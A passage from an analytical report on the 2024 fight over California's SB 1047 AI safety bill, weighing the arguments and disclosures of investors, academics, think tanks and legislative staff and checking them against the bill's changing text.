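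None of these groups estimated how much investment California would lose. NVCA's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) reports that more than 4,200 California AI startups had raised $159 billion since 2020, including $31 billion in 2024, but those figures, from the data company PitchBook, cover only money already invested. The effect on investment would have been largest for the few companies near the bill's thresholds. Wiener's switch to the familiar reasonable care test in August also weakened the complaint that the bill was vague.

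### Open models

Startups had more reason to worry about the bill's effect on other companies than about its direct effect on them. Few startups can afford to train a large model, so many build on open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, from the AI Alliance coalition, gave the example of Meta's Llama 3, which people had downloaded more than a million times and turned into more than 600 derivative models. A developer loses control of a model once others have downloaded it. If the developer remains responsible for what they do with it, the safest course is to stop publishing weights, and startups then have to rent access to models from a handful of companies.

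This argument is about the startups' suppliers, so it holds even though the startups themselves fell below the bill's thresholds and even if none of them ever trains a covered model.

Wiener's June amendments answered part of this objection by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control and making anyone who fine-tuned a model heavily enough responsible for the result. The original developer still had to consider lightly modified copies, including those whose safeguards a user had removed, and NVCA objected to that requirement. Supporters of the bill could reply that a dangerous model with removable safeguards is a poor candidate for free release.

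It is hard to say whether Meta would have stopped publishing. As evidence that companies withdraw products over regulation, a16z cited Meta's and Apple's decisions to hold back AI models or features in the European Union. These cases show that the threat is real, but Apple's dispute was over a European law on large technology platforms, which has little in common with a duty to test for catastrophic risks.

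### A state making national policy

The opponents also argued that the federal government should set safety rules for AI. NVCA cited testing guidelines that federal agencies were preparing and President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of some powerful models to report safety test results to the government. It feared that differing state rules would confuse companies without making anyone safer.

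A company that sells nationwide can follow one set of rules more easily than several. But Congress had passed no national rules, and an executive order lasts only as long as a president wants it to. Hendrycks made this point in July 2024, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

a16z thought the bill might also be unconstitutional. Under a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause, courts can strike down a state law whose burden on trade between states clearly outweighs its local benefits. a16z called the burdens of SB 1047 tremendous and its benefits "essentially nil," so this argument, too, depends on how serious one thinks the risks are.

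The firm's claims about the bill's reach are harder to reconcile. It complained that nothing in the text limited the duties to developers with a connection to California, but it also predicted that developers would escape the duties by leaving the state. A lawyer can argue both by saying that the text reaches too far and that a court would therefore narrow it. But legislators trying to predict the bill's effects could not tell from these claims whether it would reach too far or not far enough. Wiener said that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was headquartered.

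### Who was "Little Tech"?

Tan popularized the phrase "little tech" to describe startups as a political interest separate from the largest companies, and other venture capitalists adopted it. The claim that startups have separate interests has some substance. Founders know their own costs, and those who came to Lowe's event spoke for themselves. Lowe was also an unlikely ally of big technology companies, having spent years at the review company Yelp fighting Google over its search results.

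But the founders knew more about some parts of the bill than others. The signatories of YC's letter included firms in healthcare and finance, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Such companies can speak with authority about depending on other people's models, but they are less likely to know what it would cost to test a model that takes $100 million to train.

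The investors also owned parts of larger companies. The American Prospect reported that both a16z and YC held stakes in OpenAI, which opposed the bill. It also reported that a16z had invested in Facebook and that a16z co-founder Marc Andreessen sat on the board of Facebook's parent company, Meta. These accounts don't give the size of the OpenAI stakes, so it's impossible to say how much they mattered. In its August letter, a16z disclosed its nearly 100 AI investments on the first page but did not name OpenAI or Facebook among them. A footnote in the letter cites an article about OpenAI possibly losing $5 billion in a year to support the statement that even well-funded AI startups have little money left for lawyers.

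Midha called the bill "blatant regulatory capture," meaning that large companies would shape the rules to shut out smaller rivals. But the large companies did not act as if they expected to benefit. Google told legislators that the bill would make California one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI, and Meta said it would deter innovation, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Transformer found that every major AI company it examined either was lobbying against the bill or belonged to a trade group that was.

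Membership is weak evidence of a company's own views, as Transformer acknowledged. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* includes a notice that corporate partners have no vote or veto over the group's positions. A large company could also dislike a rule that hurts it but hurts its smaller rivals more. Still, the investors' stakes in small and large companies mostly gave them the same interest on this bill. The label "Little Tech" accurately described many of the people in the campaign but left out some of the campaign's financial backing.

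### What a legislator could learn from investors

Investors know things that few other witnesses do, such as how startups pay for computing, which models they build on, and what makes a financing round fall through. A legislator drafting a cost threshold should want to hear from them, and the point about cloud discounts was useful regardless of who made it.

The investors and trade associations rarely showed their evidence. a16z could have counted how many of its nearly 100 AI companies had spent $100 million on training one model, or $10 million on fine-tuning one, and published the totals without naming any company. Legislators would have learned more from those totals than from any of the letters. Without a method or data to check, they had to rely on the word of firms with a direct stake in the bill.

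In 2023, a16z told President Biden that researchers had "resolved" the problem that nobody fully understands how AI models reach their outputs. *Lies and deception*, Lovely's openly hostile account of the firm's campaign, reports that a16z partner Martin Casado later retracted the claim.

The number of letters could also mislead. On 6 August, NVCA quoted a passage about excluding "hazardous capability" that Wiener had removed in June. Its warning that the bill could "stifle innovation, harm California’s economy, and undermine America’s global leadership in AI" also appears word for word in R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*. Advocates often share drafts, and there is nothing improper in that, but a legislator who received both letters did not have two independent assessments.

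Casado, one of the bill's loudest opponents, later questioned his own role. "I’m a venture capitalist, so clearly I’ve got a bias, right?" he said in December 2024 (Brice, 2024, *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*). He thought he should contribute to the debate but not drive it, as he admitted he had on SB 1047. He hoped academics and technologists would inform policymakers from then on. He still considered SB 1047 the worst of the AI bills because it made developers liable, though he said such liability was "maybe" worth having for AI.

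Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) stayed active in AI policy after the fight over SB 1047. In 2025, it and Y Combinator backed a lobbying campaign against a New York bill that would require AI developers to write safety plans, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025). By February 2026, a16z was regularly the first outside group that senior White House officials called when weighing AI decisions, current and former aides told Bloomberg Law (*Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy*, 2026). In April 2026, federal filings showed that the firm's co-founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, had given $25 million to a political committee that supports the AI industry (Bloomberg Law, *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million*, 2026).

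## Academics for and against the bill

In the summer of 2024, academics were making the case to policymakers both for and against SB 1047. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind current AI models. Hinton and Bengio campaigned for the bill, while LeCun asked Newsom to veto it. Professors at the University of California, Berkeley, also disagreed. Stuart Russell was the first signatory of an academics' letter supporting the bill, and Ion Stoica was the first signatory of a letter opposing it.

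Both campaigns invoked the reputations of the academics on their side. In February, Senator Scott Wiener's office described Hinton and Bengio as the two most cited machine learning researchers in the world and as "godfathers" of the field. In August, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) called Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who opposed the bill, the "Godmother of AI." Citations show how much a researcher has influenced other researchers, but they are weak evidence of how juries treat developers or whether startups would leave the state.

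### Li's article and Marcus's reply

Li co-directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and founded ImageNet, a collection of labeled images that helped start the deep learning boom. She set out her objections in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (Li, 2024), published in Fortune on 6 August, the day before the Assembly Appropriations Committee was due to consider the bill.

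First, she argued that if someone misused a model, the bill would also hold its original developer liable. Since developers can't predict every use of a model, they would act defensively. Second, she thought the shutdown duty would "devastate" open-source software, because programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone else could switch off. Third, she argued that universities have far less data and computing power than companies, so their students depend on open models, and losing access to them would ruin academic research.

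Li also complained that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes and used an arbitrary threshold. Academic models fell below it, but she expected them to cross it if governments funded university research properly. She said she was not against regulation and offered to help Wiener write a better law.

Li had the most relevant expertise on universities, since she trains AI researchers and knows which models they use. She also made a legal point about liability, but cited no legal source for it.

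Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of AI companies, replied to Li in an open letter. He wrote that the bill did not require developers to predict every use, only to take reasonable safeguards against a few very serious harms. As he understood the latest text, the shutdown duty did not apply to open models that had left the developer's control. He added that a company that could spend $100 million on training was hardly "little tech." He also wrote that Li had proposed nothing to prevent mass casualties or large cyberattacks.

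Marcus was right that Wiener had already narrowed the shutdown duty, but his point about cost missed part of Li's argument, which was that universities, like startups, depend on models that other people publish. His complaint that she offered no alternative is fair, since she listed qualities that a good law should have but proposed no measures. But a critic can show that a bill is worse than no law without proposing an alternative.

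### Researchers against the bill

A group of University of California researchers also published a statement against the bill. *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047*, a page by Context Fund, the opposition group Lengerich founded, counts 43 academics in California, 21 elsewhere and 6 people from industry among the signatories. They included faculty and students from seven of the university's campuses, according to CalChamber (2024), as well as graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from Stanford and the University of Southern California.

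The signatories warned that companies would release fewer open models and that the bill's exceptions for these models were inadequate. They also called AI risk forecasting and the assessment of models' capabilities unscientific. Machine learning researchers are well placed to judge capability assessments, because they design the tests and know how unreliable the results can be. The signatories had less authority to predict that the bill would weaken California's economy.

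Academics who supported the bill replied that leading developers had already promised, at a summit in Seoul, to define intolerable risks and check whether their models came close to them. These academics did not claim that the science of testing models was finished, and the bill would have let developers change their methods as the science improved. So the researchers disagreed less about the quality of the tests than about whether the law should require developers to use imperfect ones, and they could not settle that question with technical expertise alone.

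Staff and alumni of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) called the bill a significant threat to their ability to advance research, in a letter that Context Fund quotes. Caltech would have had a developer's duties only if it trained a covered model, so the threat to most of its researchers was the indirect one that Li described.

Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who has founded several companies, shared a16z's view that lawmakers should regulate uses of AI, not the technology. According to Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, he compared AI models to electric motors, which have far more beneficial uses than harmful ones. That is a reasonable point about the average use of a model, but the bill was about rare disasters, and a technology that is beneficial in nearly every use can still need safeguards against them.

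Ng's education company, DeepLearning.AI, also published letters against the bill. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* repeated Lengerich's worry about how a future jury would judge a developer's safeguards, and referred readers to Context Fund's analysis for more. That analysis quoted Ng as an authority on AI risk. After the veto, *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* opened with "We won!"

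LeCun told policymakers not to listen to "fringe AI doomers." He was as well qualified as anyone to judge what future models could do, but he gave no reasons in that remark. "Fringe" is also an odd word for a group that included the two people who shared his Turing Award.

Reason quoted Stoica, who directs a computing laboratory at Berkeley, as saying that the bill would make the world more dangerous. In September, Stoica, Gonzalez, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) asked Newsom to reject it in *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*. The first three signatories were Berkeley professors, but most of the others were founders, executives, investors and engineers, including three people from a16z. The letter lists 228 signatures, at least four of which are duplicates. It is a few paragraphs long and offers no evidence for its claim that the bill would stifle open-source development, so its weight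 depended almost entirely on who had signed it.

Some opponents spoke as if researchers were united against the bill. Lengerich added a message to the veto letter "on behalf of the CA scientific and startup community." Reason contrasted CAIS with "mainstream experts" and did not mention Hinton or Bengio. It also attributed a sentence calling for a narrower bill to the researcher Kenneth Stanley, but Context Fund attributes that sentence to Ethan Fast, a biotechnology founder.

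### Professors for the bill

On 7 August, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, urged Newsom and the leaders of both houses to support SB 1047. They gave the letter exclusively to TIME. Bengio, Hinton and Russell are machine learning researchers, and Lawrence Lessig is a law professor at Harvard.

The four called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation." It did not require a license or permission from an agency, or impose strict liability, under which even a careful developer would have to pay for a catastrophe. They conceded the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but thought some catastrophic risks could emerge within years rather than decades. They also noted that AI systems faced fewer rules than sandwich shops. Russell repeated that comparison in 2025 when he supported SB 53,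 according to Senator Scott Wiener's office.

Three of the four could speak with authority about how models might develop, and Lessig could do so about the liability rules. None is an economist, yet they stated flatly that the bill would not drive startups away. Their best evidence was the $100 million threshold, which anyone could check in the text. They also predicted that large companies would not give up doing business in California. That was a sensible guess, but their scientific work gave it no extra support.

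A larger group followed with a letter supporting the bill about a month later, in the week before 9 September according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* (Russell, Yu, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) had about 80 signatories, just over half of them doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. At least five were law professors, which mattered because much of the dispute was about liability.

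They explained that a developer would be liable for damages only if four conditions held:

- The model caused or materially enabled a critical harm.
- Its training had passed the bill's cost and computing thresholds.
- A search engine, a weaker model or public information could not have enabled the same harm.
- The developer had failed to take reasonable care.

The signatories gave a more precise account of liability than either Li or the letters on Ng's site had.

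But they went too far when they argued that if liability made a release not worthwhile, the developer must believe the model was too dangerous. A developer could think its model was safe and still fear that a jury would wrongly blame it after a disaster, as the letter on Ng's site had warned. They were more candid about open models, which many of them used every day. They accepted that the bill might lead companies to publish fewer of these models, and said this "would not be a bad thing" where the risks were unreasonable.

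Bengio (2024) answered Li in Fortune on 15 August with *Yoshua Bengio: California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*. He wrote that society could not let companies "grade their own homework," although he had just praised the bill for relying on developers' own assessments of risk. He could reconcile these statements by saying the law would have made those assessments binding, but his phrase implied more outside testing than the bill contained.

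Bengio's example of an open model was one that its developer could no longer recall, even though people were using it to generate child sexual abuse images. The example shows why releasing a model is hard to undo, but not that SB 1047 would have helped, since such images would not normally have counted as critical harm under the bill.

The four professors also supported a weaker bill. In 2025 they signed Fathom's *Open Letter* for SB 813, which proposed voluntary AI testing. Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, co-sponsored the bill. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also signed, though he had called the enforcement rules in SB 1047 "chillingly vague." Decoded's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes* reported that less ambitious proposals were winning over opponents of the 2024 bill. People like Hammond, at least, had objected more to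 enforcement than to the idea of testing.

### From Fortune to the governor's advisory group

CalChamber's *'Godmother of AI' Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation* summarized Li's article on 7 August, within a day of its publication. It also described an outdated version of the bill, in which developers had to make a positive safety determination before training. Wiener had removed that provision in June. CalChamber cited Li again on 9 August, and on 21 August its *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024) listed "a renowned computer scientist" among the bill's opponents.

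Li's influence on Congress is harder to trace. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Like Li, she thought the bill would harm open-source development and neglected problems such as deepfakes. But Lofgren said she had reviewed the bill carefully, and she wrote only a day after Li's article came out, so she had probably formed her views before it appeared.

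According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House told Newsom on 15 August that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy." Four days later, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, one of the other seven, wrote to the speaker of the Assembly, Robert Rivas (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They credited their conclusions largely to the science committee's staff and cited several academics, but not Li.

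They sometimes described that research inaccurately. They wrote that a statistical analysis had "debunked" a report of emergent capabilities in language models, meaning abilities that appear suddenly as models grow. The analysis argued that such jumps can result from how researchers score the tests. This is a reason to doubt that the abilities appear suddenly, but it doesn't cast doubt on whether models gain them.

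Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, came out against the bill on 16 August. In a passage CalChamber quoted, she said the law should enable small entrepreneurs and academia, not big technology companies, to dominate AI. Li had said the bill would hurt startups and academia, among others. Pelosi may have drawn on Li, although a16z and Y Combinator had been making the same case for startups since June.

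When Newsom vetoed the bill, he proposed that a group of researchers led by Li develop guardrails for future legislation (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). His complaint about the bill's threshold also resembled hers. The appointment shows that he trusted Li as an expert, but not that her article changed his mind. Li had been an issue advocate in August, and the new job called for something closer to an honest broker.

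### Company ties and disclosure

Li had also founded World Labs, an AI startup in which a16z had invested. Her article did not mention the company, and its introductory line identified her only as a computer scientist. CalChamber listed her Stanford posts, and Context Fund listed those and her seat on a United Nations advisory board, but not her startup. Brice did mention World Labs in Fortune's report on the veto, writing that it had raised $230 million.

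At that size, World Labs would have had to spend more than two-fifths of the money it had raised to train a single covered model, so its direct interest in defeating the bill was probably modest. But it was an AI company with money from the bill's most prominent opponent in venture capital, and Li was writing about the bill's effect on startups. Readers should have had that information alongside her argument, even if they could have found it elsewhere.

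In Li's defense, her main concern was academic research, her article openly opposed the bill, and nothing in it shows that a16z was involved. Hendrycks's critics had also pointed to a financial interest, his stake in Gray Swan, without showing that it had shaped his views, and he gave up that stake. The same standard should apply to both. Their audiences needed to know about their financial interests, but those interests did not make their arguments wrong.

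Other academics signed letters that gave only their university posts.

| Academic | Position on the bill | Description in the letter | Other tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Against | Professor, New York University | Chief AI scientist at Meta |
| Ion Stoica and Matei Zaharia | Against | Professors, UC Berkeley | Co-founders of the data and AI company Databricks |
| Geoffrey Hinton | For | Emeritus professor, University of Toronto | Formerly at Google |
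| Gary Marcus | For | Emeritus professor, New York University | Founded an AI company that Uber bought |
| Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre | For | Professors, MIT and UC Santa Cruz | Leaders of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation |

LeCun's omission of his job at Meta was the most serious, because he worked there at the time and Meta opposed the bill. Three other people on the same letter gave Meta as their employer. Context Fund, by contrast, listed both LeCun's job at Meta and Ng's companies. Hinton's past at Google does not explain his support for the bill, since Google opposed it. Marcus named his former company when he signed his reply to Li. Tegmark and Aguirre had no obvious financial interest, but they had an institutional commitment to regulation that a legislator counting independent professors would have wanted to know about.

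Fortune disclosed that Senator Scott Wiener's office had "facilitated" Bengio's article, but did not explain whether the senator's staff had only helped to place it or had also worked on the text. Wiener's office then cited the article in a press release as evidence of scientific support for the bill.

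## Think tanks and legislative staff as analysts

Most of the professors who wrote about SB 1047 already supported or opposed it. Legislators who wanted less committed advice could turn to think tanks or to the staff of the committees that heard the bill. Neither group had sponsored it, though some think tanks and staff members had strong views about it.

### From explaining the bill to opposing it

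The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank best known for foreign policy, came closest to neutrality. On 11 September, with the bill on Newsom's desk, *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) summarized the final text and both sides' arguments. It ended with the questions the governor had to answer: whether frontier models could cause a catastrophe, whether the federal government would act in time, and whether it would be better to regulate misuse. Kohler also mentioned Li's reported work on an AI startup, which her own article had left out.

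This is close to what Pielke means by an honest broker. But Kohler did not estimate what any of the options would cost or prevent, so Newsom got good questions but little help answering them.

After the veto, Kohler and Klaus (2024) recommended in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that future bills keep mandatory safety duties and independent audits. They asked opponents to say how severe, likely and imminent they thought the harms were, and supporters to say how far they would restrict AI development to prevent those harms. They also called the bill's early perjury penalties "arguably extraneous."

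The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* on 27 September 2024, two days before the veto. The paper took no explicit position on the bill but listed false claims that opponents had made about it.

Two writers at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, criticized the bill. Rinehart (2024), in *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape*, objected mainly on legal grounds. Bailey (2024), in *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer AI Policies*, welcomed Newsom's veto. R Street, a free-market think tank, published a coalition letter asking legislators to change the bill substantially or withdraw it, and later signed the joint letter requesting a veto.

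Dean Ball was the quickest of these critics to respond, publishing *California's Effort to Strangle AI* in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, the week Wiener introduced the bill. He worked at Stanford's Hoover Institution at the time and was at the Mercatus Center by May.

| Analysis | Position on the bill | Use of its text | Whose claims it corrected or criticized | Funders and ties disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
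| Kohler, Carnegie | None | Summary with short quotations | Neither side's | Author's post; no funders |
| Kohler and Klaus, Carnegie | Favored mandatory safety duties in future bills | Summary | Both sides' | Authors' posts; no funders |
| Brookings | None stated | Quotations and comparison of versions | Opponents' only | "Diverse" funders, none named |
| Hyperdimensional, by Ball | Against | Long quotations from the February text | Supporters' | Author's employer; no funders |
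| Rinehart, AEI | Against | Some quotations from the final text | Supporters' | None |
| Bailey, AEI | Against | Quotations from the veto message only | Supporters' | None |
| R Street's coalition letter | Against | Paraphrase | None | Separate list of signatories; no funders |

None of these analysts named their funders alongside their work, so readers could not tell from the analyses whether a company affected by the bill had helped pay for any of them.

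Support from think tanks is harder to find. The Future Society appears on the Senate committee's April list of supporters and the Assembly committee's June list. The Future of Life Institute and the Foresight Institute, which promotes emerging technologies, appear only on the Senate list. Neither list includes a large general-purpose think tank.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which studies defense policy, came close to endorsing the bill's premise. Both committees quoted its warning that waiting for concrete harms would "almost certainly result in regulation being too late." But CNAS was arguing for regulating frontier AI in general, and it was not on either list.

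### What the critics got right

Ball admitted that he was not a lawyer and said that his argument partly assumed that open-source AI was good for the world. He quoted the bill at length and found real problems in it. The February text already included a clause that covered models for matching others on benchmarks, and Ball saw that it could reach startups. He noticed that some developers would have to follow "all covered guidance," which included advice from the state, a federal standards agency and outside experts, even if these sources contradicted one another.

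Senate staff raised similar concerns in April. They asked who would choose the benchmarks and said the language on guidance was arguably too vague. By late June, Wiener had dropped the benchmark test, and the bill required developers only to consider the guidance. Nothing shows that Ball caused these changes, but they suggest he had read the bill well.

Ball read the penalties less accurately. He wrote that a developer who was wrong about a model's safety would be guilty of a felony, although the text he had just quoted required only that a developer could "reasonably exclude" the danger. In *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*, published on an economics blog in April, Ball (2024) wrote that developers would have to "guarantee" the absence of hazardous capabilities.

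Other opponents used similar language. R Street's coalition letter also used the word "guarantee," and Texas Public Policy Foundation's *The California Approach* referred to an assurance of "zero possibility." Chamber of Progress, a trade association, cited a newspaper article by Ball to support its case in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. Ball also worked with people who disagreed with him, and wrote a survey on the bill jointly with the AI Policy Institute, a polling organization.

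Rinehart complained that the bill's supporters knew more about technology than law, and he had a good example. Earlier versions of the bill required companies that sold access to covered models or large computing clusters to publish uniform prices, and banned unlawful price discrimination. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, wondered why a law would ban something already illegal. Rinehart recognized the section as an attempt to regulate prices, like the rules that telephone companies had fought over for decades. Economic Security California Action had made a similar point to senators, saying the section would stop Amazon, Google and Microsoft from favoring some customers over others. Wiener eventually removed the section.

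Rinehart was less convincing on reasonable care. He quoted a blog commenter who had applied a formula named after the judge Learned Hand. Under this formula, a company must take a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and *L* is the size of the loss. If a catastrophe would destroy $100 trillion, roughly the value of the world economy, and has a 10 percent chance of happening, then a developer would have to take any precaution that cost less than $10 trillion.

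Rinehart called this absurd and blamed the bill. But one precaution rarely removes a whole risk, so *P* should be how much the precaution lowers the probability. On the same assumptions, a test that cut the chance of catastrophe from 10 percent to 9.999 percent would be worth $1 billion, a ten-thousandth of the commenter's figure. Also, as Kohler and Klaus pointed out, tort law already required AI developers to take reasonable care. If that standard led to absurd results, it would do so even without SB 1047.

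Rinehart claimed that the bill probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, but this is hard to assess because he did not explain how a court would reach that conclusion. He said his view of the shutdown duty built on a commentary by John Villasenor of Brookings, so Brookings scholars had helped both sides.

Bailey accepted that advanced models might be dangerous. He mainly argued that delay also leads to deaths by slowing research into drugs and rare diseases. This is a real tradeoff, which supporters of the bill seldom addressed. But Bailey did not estimate how much research the bill would have delayed, and it would have imposed no duties on most companies and laboratories that use AI.

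### Was Brookings a broker or an advocate?

There is a good case that Brookings was acting as an honest broker. It asked Newsom to base his decision on the bill's actual text and likely consequences, but did not ask him to sign it. It also said that some of the disagreement was genuine, including over whether to regulate models or their uses.

Brookings also acknowledged faults in the bill's drafting. Under the 16 May version, a developer could alter someone else's model indefinitely without taking on liability for it. The June version limited the shutdown duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer," but it also applied the duty to "a covered model" without that limit. Brookings therefore thought it unclear whether Li had misrepresented the bill when she said the duty would kill open-source AI. A list of false claims could also consist mostly of opponents' statements without being biased,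 if opponents made most of the false claims.

The case that Brookings was an advocate rests on which claims it chose to check. Readers who see only one side's mistakes tend to trust the other side more, and supporters had made mistakes that Brookings was well placed to catch. In June, Assembly staff had told the open-source community to "rest easy" because the shutdown duty covered only models that developers controlled. Brookings explained that the bill's wording was ambiguous on that point but did not mention the staff's assurance.

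Brookings also made an error that favored the bill. It wrote that SB 1047 had originally defined covered models only by the computing power used to train them, omitting the benchmark test that Ball had quoted in February. That test gave startups a sound reason to worry, so leaving it out makes their early complaints look more careless than they were.

Brookings was a broker in what it asked of Newsom, but it leaned towards advocacy in choosing which errors to discuss. A few paragraphs on supporters' mistakes would have made its analysis much easier to defend as a neutral check.

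### Committee staff

Legislative staff write for members who are about to vote, and they can propose amendments for the committee to adopt. Kohler, Rinehart and Brookings, by contrast, published these analyses after the legislature had passed the bill, when only Newsom could still act on them.

Staff also recommend changes and sometimes defend the result, so they are not neutral in the way a broker is. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) told members that the bill's requirements "are not onerous." Its staff pointed to the $100 million threshold and to companies' claims that they already assessed risks in similar ways. These reasons were relevant, but staff did not estimate what compliance would cost.

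The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) discussed risk by quoting the CAIS statement on extinction, the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause in AI development, and CNAS. Assembly staff reprinted that passage with credit, so a legislator who read both analyses had only one account of the danger. Both committees named the Action Fund as a sponsor of the bill, but neither mentioned its connection to CAIS when quoting the statement.

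Senate staff also answered too quickly Chamber of Progress's claim that the threats were imaginary. Staff replied that industry leaders and leading academics took the threats seriously, and quoted Hinton and Bengio in support of the bill. This was good evidence that many experts were worried, but much weaker evidence that they were right. Staff quoted no researcher who doubted the risk.

### Certifying a model that did not exist

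The two committees disagreed about one of the opponents' main objections, which concerned the limited duty exemption. A developer had to certify this exemption, originally called a positive safety determination, before training.

A coalition of trade associations led by CalChamber said SB 1047 put developers in a "catch-22." As the coalition read it, the bill required developers to certify a model before training it, but they had to train and test the model to know whether it was safe. On that reading, no one could train a frontier model.

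In April, Senate staff rejected the claim that the bill required developers to make a positive safety determination before training a model. They quoted the clause, which required a developer only to "determine whether it can make" one. A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model after meeting the bill's other duties, and staff expected most developers to do so. After training, the developer could test the model and try again to qualify.

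The early June text made it even clearer that developers had a choice, saying that a developer "may" determine whether a model qualified. One way to qualify was to show that the new model would be no more capable than an existing model that was clearly safe. Ball had conceded in February that developers could predict benchmark scores fairly well before training, so this comparison was possible in principle. But this option had little practical use, because few companies would spend $100 million to train a model no better than one they could already get.

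The coalition nevertheless sent the Assembly committee almost the same paragraph, updated with the exemption's new name. This time, staff accepted the argument and said the exemption put developers in "an impossible position."

Senate staff had read the clause more accurately than the coalition did, since developers could train a model without claiming the exemption. But the coalition had found a real weakness in it. To use the exemption, developers had to judge a model's safety when they knew least about it, so few could honestly have claimed it.

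Another paragraph of the bill was closer to the trap the coalition described. It barred developers without the exemption from starting to train a model if there remained an unreasonable risk that someone, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm. Developers did not have to be certain, but they had to forecast the risk before training the model, and an unfavorable forecast would have stopped the project. Senate staff listed this rule in their summary but did not discuss it when they answered the coalition.

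The Assembly committee's amendments removed both provisions. Staff said they removed the exemption because the coalition objected to it and because it made little sense to exempt some models from a bill that treated all models above a certain size as risky. They deleted the ban on starting training without comment.

Under the new text, the main safety judgment came after training, when there was a model to test. Developers still had to make some predictions, because they had to write the safety and security protocol before training.

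The coalition had won the argument, but the fix also removed a possible way to avoid the bill's duties, and CalChamber continued to oppose the bill.

### What legislators could use

The dispute over the exemption shows why quoting the bill helped. Legislators could compare the coalition's complaint with the words "determine whether it can make." Ball's long quotations also let a careful reader check his claim about felonies. R Street's coalition letter was harder to check. It said that the limited duty exemption "would require developers to guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models, and a legislator who had only the letter would not have learned that the exemption was optional.

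Proposed wording was also useful because it gave committees an amendment to vote on. The signatories of R Street's letter asked for "substantial changes" without drafting any. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, asked in April for either state audits or mandatory independent ones. Senate staff thought independent audits might be critical, and the Assembly committee made them mandatory in June. The institute also asked Wiener to drop the $500 million minimum for damage from cyberattacks, but he kept it.

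Assembly staff printed their changes to the bill's main duties in full and explained them. At the time, the bill excluded harms that someone could have caused about as easily without the model. Staff pointed out that this might exempt a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because its creator could have used a knife instead. They narrowed the exclusion to harms caused by publicly available information but called this solution "imperfect," and Wiener agreed to keep working on it.

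Staff also acknowledged that they did not know which models would be dangerous. They thought GPT-4, then one of the most advanced models, was unlikely to be capable of critical harm. But they said that a future model of its size might be, and that models ten times larger might be harmless. They therefore proposed letting the Frontier Model Division adjust the computing thresholds from 2027.

They left it to the legislature to change the $100 million figure, and warned that it might become too high as computing got cheaper. The signatories of R Street's letter had noticed a related problem: the bill could cover one company but not a competitor that trained a similar model six months later for less money.

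Staff were most doubtful about the bill's rule on fine-tuning. The original developer would remain responsible for a modified model until someone had retrained it with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the minimum for a new covered model. Yet OpenAI had said that as few as 50 to 100 examples could begin to change a model's behavior. Staff estimated this at roughly 200,000 tokens, the fragments of text a model processes. According to leaked figures, which staff warned might be unreliable, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many.

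Staff doubted that a developer could guarantee its model's safety across such a wide range of modifications, although a change in behavior is not necessarily a dangerous new ability. Wiener's later $10 million minimum for fine-tuning did not resolve this problem for the original developer.

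## Testing the claims about cost

Opponents predicted that SB 1047 would send developers to jail, burden startups and end open-source AI. Supporters called it a light-touch bill that spared small companies. The text kept changing while they argued. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions from 5 June to 22 August alone, so a fair test of a July claim uses the July text, not the version Newsom vetoed.

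### Jail for failing to foresee misuse

The startups that signed YC's letter wrote that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software." The letter was public by 1 July, when Wiener answered it. Both June versions of the bill required a company's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury.

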